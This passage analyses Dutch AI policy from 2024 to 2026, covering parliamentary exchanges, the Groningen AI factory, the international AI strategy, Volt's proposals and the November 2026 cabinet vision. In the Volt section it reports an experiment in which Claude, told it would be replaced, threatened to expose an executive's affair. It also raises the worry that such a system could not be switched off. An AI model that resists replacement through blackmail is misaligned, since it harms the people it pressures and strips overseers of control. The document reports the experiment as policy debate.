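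The Socialist Party (SP) objected that technology companies were training models on artists' work and then competing with those artists. The cabinet thought such training probably fell under the copyright exception for text and data mining, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the exception covers generative AI. The exception lets a company copy works without permission or payment if it has lawful access and the owner has not expressly reserved the right. A reservation does not apply retroactively. In the Tweede Kamer exchange, the SP asked whether artists had enough protection, and van Huffelen referred to unemployment benefit and social assistance.

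Parties on the right asked more practical questions. The VVD asked how the already full electricity grid would cope and whether the data protection authority had enough capacity. The authority had about €41 million for 2024, and van Huffelen promised only to discuss the matter with it. The farmers' party BBB asked what share of workers AI would affect. Van Huffelen cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI. In slightly more than half of those jobs, AI is likely to support workers more than replace them. The rest, somewhat under 30 percent of all jobs, have a higher risk of falling demand and wages. She would not estimate how many people would need retraining.

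New Social Contract (NSC), a centrist party, doubted that higher productivity would automatically bring more free time and fairly shared prosperity. The cabinet agreed that it would not, and called the distribution a political choice. D66, whose complaint was the opposite of GroenLinks-PvdA's, wanted the government to push harder for AI in health care. It also asked what the ELSA labs had produced besides cooperation. Van Huffelen named research questions and a new call for proposals, but hardly any results.

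GroenLinks-PvdA asked whether models could show doubt when an answer was uncertain or unverified. Van Huffelen called false output possibly one of the greatest obstacles to using language models safely in systems that affect society. She said developers can clean the training data or connect a model to a database of checked information, but no existing technique completely prevents the problem. She did not answer the question about showing doubt, and pointed instead to digital skills, GPT-NL and the labels that the AI Act requires on AI-generated content. Those labels identify a text's origin, which is of limited help in judging whether it is true.

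In the vision, the cabinet defined artificial general intelligence as technology that performs at or above human level across a wide range of fields. It added that large powers and companies were competing to build it, and that Dutch and European companies lacked the means to take part. GroenLinks-PvdA found the passage vague and asked whether the cabinet was developing a strategy. Van Huffelen answered that scientists agreed that nobody had yet built such a system but disagreed about whether and when someone would. She said the government would follow developments. She added that if a model showed signs of general intelligence, its risks could count as systemic risks under the AI Act, and the developer would have to reduce them. She did not promise a strategy or describe what those signs might be.

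NSC feared that people could lose control of the technology and asked for an international, risk-based AI strategy like the existing one for cybersecurity. The pro-European party Volt, which returned to AI in a 2026 policy paper, wanted the cabinet to include existential risk in the vision. In reply, van Huffelen cited a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which, she wrote, a majority put the chance of human extinction above 5 percent. The cabinet acknowledged the long-term threat, but argued in the Tweede Kamer exchange that research into safer models, international agreements and monitoring of what AI can do often help against both present and future risks.

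This was a considerable change from 2019, when Ollongren set general AI aside because it existed only in theory. The argument about shared measures is also partly right, because testing a model can reveal both discrimination and dangerous abilities. But it does not cover what the state should do if the tests fail or a developer ignores the results, and NSC had specifically asked for measures to limit the damage from future incidents.

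### What came of it

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a count of AI in central government. Seventy organisations reported 433 systems that they were using, testing or developing. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5 percent appeared in the public algorithm register. The count covered all kinds of AI and relied on self-reporting, but it still raised doubts about the cabinet's promise in the vision that the government would set a good example. In June van Huffelen had told the House that ministries would enter at least all their high-risk algorithms in the register by 2025, but an organisation cannot be sure whether a system is high-risk if it has not assessed it.

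The cabinet had already taken a strict provisional position on generative AI in 2023, which it repeated in the vision. Before each use, a central government organisation had to carry out a privacy assessment and an assessment of the algorithm's effects, for example on human rights. It then had to ask its chief information officer and data protection officer for advice. Staff could not use tools that the government had no contract for, such as the public version of ChatGPT, where this risked breaking the law, unless both provider and user could show that they complied. The government insisted that this was not a categorical ban, though it probably made little difference to a civil servant who wanted to summarise a document.

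In April 2025 the government replaced this position with one for all layers of government, and published practical guidance with it. The new position gave organisations more room to use generative AI, provided that they did so responsibly, obeyed the law and considered the risks beforehand. The cabinet had scheduled the guidance for 2023–2024 and in June 2024 still expected to send it to the House after the summer. Until the guidance appeared, civil servants had mainly the provisional position and any rules their own ministries had drawn up.

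The AI advisory council made even less progress. Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski had obtained a second motion for it in 2023, and the cabinet presented it in the vision as a possible "Rapid Response Team" that could advise ministers on urgent developments. By June 2024, three ministries had discussed it many times without deciding whom it would advise or what powers it would have. NSC asked why the plan was still at the exploratory stage, and van Huffelen referred the party to her answers to the VVD, which did not explain the delay. She told Volt that, as an advisory body, the team could not intervene by itself, despite its name. In January 2026, two years after the vision, academics called on the government to set up an independent AI advisory council.

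## From computing power to the 2026 cabinet vision

In 2024 van Huffelen defended the use of foreign AI models, arguing that Dutch organisations would otherwise fall behind and lose autonomy. Her successors increasingly saw dependence on these models as a risk to the economy and national security. Donald Trump returned to the American presidency in January 2025 with the heads of large technology companies among his allies. A few weeks later, a speech in Munich by his vice-president, J.D. Vance, made many Europeans doubt whether Europe and America still shared democratic values. The United States also produced 73 percent of foundation models, the large general models on which other applications build.

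On 3 February 2025 the Dutch data protection authority warned people to be careful with the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, because the Chinese state would probably store what they typed. Two days later state secretary Zsolt Szabó banned civil servants from using it. The cabinet also took DeepSeek as a sign that newcomers still had a chance, because the company had made its models more efficient through better algorithms and not only through faster chips.

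In a December letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the cabinet wrote that the AI race between the United States and China was redefining power relations, with huge investments aimed at a breakthrough such as artificial general intelligence.

The cabinet's answer to dependence was "open strategic autonomy". In 2025 the Dutch government defined this as the EU's ability to protect public interests based on its own insights and choices, in cooperation with international partners, and to be resilient in an interconnected world. Because the definition refers to the EU as a whole, a supercomputer in another member state contributes to this autonomy much as one in the Netherlands does.

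### Three options for computing power

The 2019 action plan had provided €18 million for the national supercomputer at SURF, but the machine was not suitable for developing very large models. Three ministries therefore examined how Dutch researchers and companies could get more computing power, and the Dutch government (2025) presented the options to the House on 18 April.

The Netherlands could keep using the computing power that the market and other European countries already offered, but the cabinet objected that this would build no new expertise and leave the country dependent on developments elsewhere. Investing in facilities in other member states would strengthen European cooperation and give Dutch users access, but a machine abroad would do less to attract people and companies to the Dutch AI sector. The cabinet preferred to build an AI factory in the Netherlands and kept the other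 two options open as additions.

An AI factory combines a supercomputer designed for AI with data storage and expert support. It belongs to a network run by EuroHPC, a partnership of the European Commission, member states and private parties that pays part of the cost. Small innovative companies, researchers and public bodies can use it to develop and test models before they reach the market. The cabinet expected the Netherlands to concentrate on specialised models in fields where it was already strong, such as plant breeding, medical diagnosis and high-tech manufacturing. Its own technology would also give the country an alternative if access to American models became impossible or undesirable.

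The economic argument is the better reason for choosing a Dutch location, since a factory abroad could also serve European autonomy. The cabinet supported this argument with a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. That estimate covers the use of generative AI worldwide, so it is weak evidence of the return on one public supercomputer. The factory would also be a limited fallback. It is for pre-commercial work, so it will not replace the American services that Dutch offices use every day, and its processors will probably be American-designed.

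In April the cabinet had no budget for the plan. It also needed electricity from a crowded grid and a structure for public and private partners to run the facility together. The House added pressure with one motion calling for a Dutch facility and another asking the cabinet to consider the facility's effects on the landscape, energy, water and the use of waste heat. EuroHPC had already approved thirteen factories in two rounds, and the cabinet feared that the European money would run out, so it aimed for the deadline of 30 June 2025.

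### The AI factory in Groningen

Groningen had space, available power and a possible source of regional money. This was Nij Begun, the state's recovery programme for the area where gas extraction had caused earthquakes. EuroHPC approved its contribution in the autumn, and the Dutch government (2025) gave the full financing in a letter of 19 December:

| Source | € million |
|---|---|
| EuroHPC | 71.7 |
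| Groningen and northern Drenthe, through Nij Begun | 60.0 |
| Ministry of Economic Affairs | 31.0 |
| Ministry of Defence | 30.0 |
| Ministry of Education | 3.9 |
| Ministries of the Interior, Agriculture and Health (2.0 each) | 6.0 |
| Total | 202.6 |

The national ministries pay just over a third of the total. Defence contributes almost as much as Economic Affairs and fifteen times as much as Health, although Dutch AI policy often uses health care as an example. The consortium consists of SURF, TNO, AIC4NL, a new foundation for the factory, and Samenwerking Noord, a network of organisations in the northern Netherlands.

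The consortium was due to open the expert centre in April 2026. The cabinet expected the supercomputer in late 2027 or early 2028, depending on how quickly EuroHPC could buy it. Until then, the plan was to help Dutch users apply for time on supercomputers in other member states, so in practice the country starts with a version of the lower-ranked option. In November 2026 the cabinet was still working on a plan for the factory, which it promised for early 2027. The consortium must carry out a midterm review in 2029, when the supercomputer will have been running for two years at most.

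In 2025, the European Commission also proposed five much larger "gigafactories" to train and run the next generation of the most advanced models. Private investors would pay most of the construction costs and all the running costs, while governments could help by guaranteeing that they would buy computing time. A country that wanted a gigafactory had to commit money before the competition opened.

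At the ministry's request, the research firm Ecorys studied the case for a Dutch gigafactory. It concluded that a single large site would mainly be useful for training frontier models, which no Dutch company was able to do. It expected strong growth in demand for inference, the computing needed to run trained models. Several smaller sites would be enough for inference, and the country could add them as demand grew. Ecorys also pointed to the high costs, the choice of location and the full electricity grid.

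This was a good reason not to rush into a single huge facility, but the shortage remained. The Wennink report, which the cabinet cited, put the EU's share of the world's advanced computing power at 5 percent and the United States' share at 74 percent. The caretaker cabinet had reserved no money by December 2025 and expected to have to decide by January. In June 2026 Volt was still urging its successor to find the money.

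### AI in government

The Netherlands' Digitalisation Strategy of 2025 made AI one of six priorities for the whole government. In *Priority 3*, the cabinet wrote that AI would affect every process public bodies use to carry out policy, and that this required an integrated approach. It wanted to use AI to improve services and maintain their quality despite staff shortages, while regulating transparency and safety and maintaining democratic oversight. The strategy moved attention from individual experiments to the whole government, but its aims were close to those of the 2024 vision.

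The next cabinet also looked to AI to shrink the civil service. *Aan de slag* (2026), the coalition agreement of 30 January between D66, VVD and CDA, promised a lean and effective government. A plan to cut 25,000 civil service posts, partly through AI, followed in October. Counting on AI for savings is riskier than using it to fill vacancies, because if the system disappoints after staff have left, their work still has to be done.

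### The international strategy

On 3 July 2026 the cabinet of prime minister Rob Jetten published *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, a strategy for its dealings with other countries on AI. Its three goals were to make the Netherlands and Europe more competitive, to strengthen their sovereignty in AI, and to promote responsible and safe use. The strategy set out twelve lines of action based on these goals. It did not cover domestic policy.

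The cabinet considered full independence neither feasible nor desirable. It preferred to reduce the riskiest dependencies, spread trade over more partners and invest where the Netherlands could be or become indispensable. Its best example of an indispensable industry was Dutch chip-machine manufacturing. The EU's market of 450 million relatively wealthy consumers was another source of influence, because companies have to meet European requirements to gain access to it. The cabinet also counted the country's good research institutions and experience in cybersecurity as strengths.

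On competitiveness, the cabinet planned joint European investments and wanted to use embassies and trade missions to find customers abroad, since the Dutch AI sector was still too small to grow on its home market alone. The second goal included keeping access to the most advanced models. For the third, the cabinet wanted to spread European norms and standards, protect human rights, and work with other countries against AI-driven threats, including in the military domain. It noted that international efforts to agree on responsible use were fragmented and not keeping pace with the technology.

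This is a realistic strategy for a small trading country, but it depends on bargaining power that the Netherlands only partly controls. Chip machines give the country influence over a supplier's customers but don't give it an AI model of its own. Its influence through European rules also weakens when the EU relaxes them. In May 2026, for example, negotiators agreed to delay some of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by a year.

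### Calls for a bolder plan

An initiative called AI Plan produced the National AI Deltaplan in 2025. Its name refers to the flood defences the Netherlands built after the 1953 flood. The cabinet counted it among the reports that called for investment in AI infrastructure. A second report, *Europe2031*, used a scenario to show what might happen if Europe's AI strategy lacked ambition or fell behind the technology.

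The cabinet replied to both in November 2026, on the day it published its own vision. Its *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026) said their shared message, that the Netherlands and Europe had to act now to keep control of their future, was important. The Deltaplan was then about a year old, and the decisions on computing power had not yet been made.

Volt wanted much more government intervention. On 18 June 2026 its leader, Laurens Dassen, set out seventeen proposals in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, arguing that existing policy was too fragmented, too noncommittal and too slow. As evidence of parliament's lack of urgency, he counted the motions on AI. Forty were mainly about opportunities and 29 expressed concern, but only eight asked the government to regulate. Over the same period members had submitted 916 motions on asylum.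 Such a count measures parliament's attention rather than the quality of policy, and much AI regulation is made by the EU.

Dassen opened with an experiment by the American AI company Anthropic, in which its model Claude had access to a fictional company's email. Claude found that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair. Dassen used this to ask what would happen if people could not reliably switch off an AI that managed the electricity grid or defence. The example made the problem of losing control more concrete than the cabinet had in 2024.

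Several of Dassen's proposals concerned work and company power. Firms that replaced employees with AI would pay a tax to finance retraining. Government and citizens would get a joint seat on the boards of the largest technology companies. Individuals could face criminal prosecution for breaking AI rules, and companies that persistently ignored European AI law would lose access to the EU market. He also asked for an AI advisory council to "finally" be set up, since the 2024 vision had raised the idea but none had been created.

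He wanted a worldwide coalition, a ban on AI that posed too great a risk to human dignity, and a non-proliferation treaty modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. Chips would contain a mechanism that showed where and how people used them, so that compliance could be checked. The Dutch government was to encourage scientists and companies such as ASML to develop it. This was one of his more original ideas, because a treaty does little if nobody can verify compliance and the Netherlands has an unusual position in the chip industry. But chip designers, most of them American, would have to build in the mechanism, not ASML.

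Dassen also wanted the government to use only European AI, to pay for participation in the gigafactory scheme, and to let public investment bodies take risks without having to earn all their money back. Using only European AI was hard to reconcile with the cabinet's international strategy, published two weeks later, in which access to the most advanced models was part of sovereignty. A complete switch would create demand for European AI, but civil servants would have to accept weaker tools if European suppliers could not keep up.

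The Dutch government's *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026) followed on 25 September. The cabinet agreed that the impact of AI would only grow, and wanted to use its opportunities while controlling its effects. It disagreed with the initiatiefnota mainly about how much the state should spend and forbid.

### Choosing AI for everyone

On 6 November 2026 the House received the Dutch government's *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 28-page letter subtitled "choosing AI for everyone". Economic Affairs took the lead, as it had in 2019. Its state secretary, Willemijn Aerdts, was responsible for the digital economy and digital sovereignty. The cabinet wrote that AI was already changing society, the economy, government and national security, and that present choices would determine how much influence the Netherlands kept.

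IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) summarises the vision's three pillars. The cabinet wants people to develop and use AI responsibly, with attention to ethics, transparency and the effects on people. It also wants access to advanced technology without depending on a handful of foreign companies, and it wants to steer the AI transition according to public values such as fundamental rights and safety. The pillar on access is the main change from 2024, when the cabinet treated dependence as one problem among many. It is also the hardest to achieve, because the most advanced models come from the companies the cabinet does not want to depend on.

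In November, the cabinet chose five priority sectors where it saw economic opportunities and social problems coincide: health care, energy, food production, security and high tech. These sectors cover a large part of the economy. The choice was not entirely consistent with the July strategy, which had prioritised logistics but not energy.

For companies, the cabinet is developing a digital marketplace with tested AI applications and reusable components. Public bodies are to adopt tools that have worked elsewhere in government and buy more of them together, which spreads the development costs. The cabinet also wants to remove obstacles for small and medium-sized firms. Growing technology companies should find it easier to raise money through a new National Investment Institution and an agency for disruptive innovation, NADI. An action programme on digital resilience and Prometheus, an initiative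 for AI-based cybersecurity, are meant to help protect against hackers.

Under the vision, the Netherlands would keep working with the United States while seeking other partners. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the cabinet wanted to work with other EU members and with four "middle powers": Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The cabinet also sought stable relations with the United States and China, and the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips, computing power and AI infrastructure. This is consistent with the cabinet's definition of open strategic autonomy, which includes cooperation, but it means that the Netherlands is trying to reduce its dependence on American technology partly through a group that the United States leads.

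On the same day, the cabinet responded in a separate letter to the Social and Economic Council's advice on AI and work, which the 2024 vision had listed as a measure. In that letter, *Kabinetsreactie op het SER-advies over werk en AI* (2026), the cabinet wrote that AI would change society and that the question was how to steer the change responsibly. It also wanted the Netherlands and Europe to develop their own AI capabilities where this was necessary and promising. Aerdts and the education minister planned a "media pact" with public and private media organisations, which would include agreements on how AI systems use journalism.

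### A possible safety institute

Members of parliament returned to the question of very capable AI in June 2026, when the House's public expenditure committee asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop or further regulate development. Aerdts (2026) replied that AI was gradually improving at more and more tasks, would outperform many people at a growing number of them, and would have a gradually but steadily increasing impact. Gradual progress makes it harder to set a limit because there is no obvious moment to apply it.

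On 10 September, Chris Stoffer of the orthodox Protestant party SGP submitted questions about a researcher who had left Anthropic and accused it and its competitor OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Aerdts (2026) answered on 26 October, also on behalf of the minister of Justice and Security, in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s*.

Jetten had reacted sooner. On 17 September, *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reported that he wanted a Dutch AI safety institute like those in other European countries. *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reported that he also wanted a group of European countries to move faster on international rules, and that the Netherlands planned talks on stricter safeguards the following week, around the UN General Assembly.

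In the vision, the cabinet was more cautious than the prime minister had been. It was still examining whether to set up an institute modelled on the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often with the cooperation of the companies that make them. A Dutch institute would identify new risks, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, and help to deal with them. It could also give ministers technical knowledge of their own, which they lacked when the House asked about general AI in 2024. It would need skilled staff and access to unreleased models, which a small country may not be able to get. Advice on the institute is due in December 2026 and does not seem to have appeared in the first days of the month.

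### Money and public influence

The only funding figure in the vision is €120 million, available from 2027, for Dutch participation in a European AI project. The cabinet had already set this money aside in September. It is less than AiNed's €189 million grant but more than the ministries' combined contribution to the factory in Groningen. The cabinet wrote that infrastructure, talent and research needed more "targeted and structural investment", but did not say how much.

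Dassen called the vision "a toothless tiger" and said that AI could not be a top priority without a budget. The vision contains no new money. In it, the cabinet says it intends to publish further plans in the first quarter of 2027, setting out how much computing power the country needs and what it will do about data centres. Jetten leads a minority government, so he will need opposition votes to fund these plans.

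A coalition called ZZD complained instead that the cabinet had not listened to the public. The cabinet accepts that some technically possible uses of AI may be undesirable, and it plans to let people give their views on the opportunities and limits of AI through a government website in 2027 and 2028. But by then it will already have chosen its sectors and partners and, if it keeps to its timetable, presented its plans for computing power.
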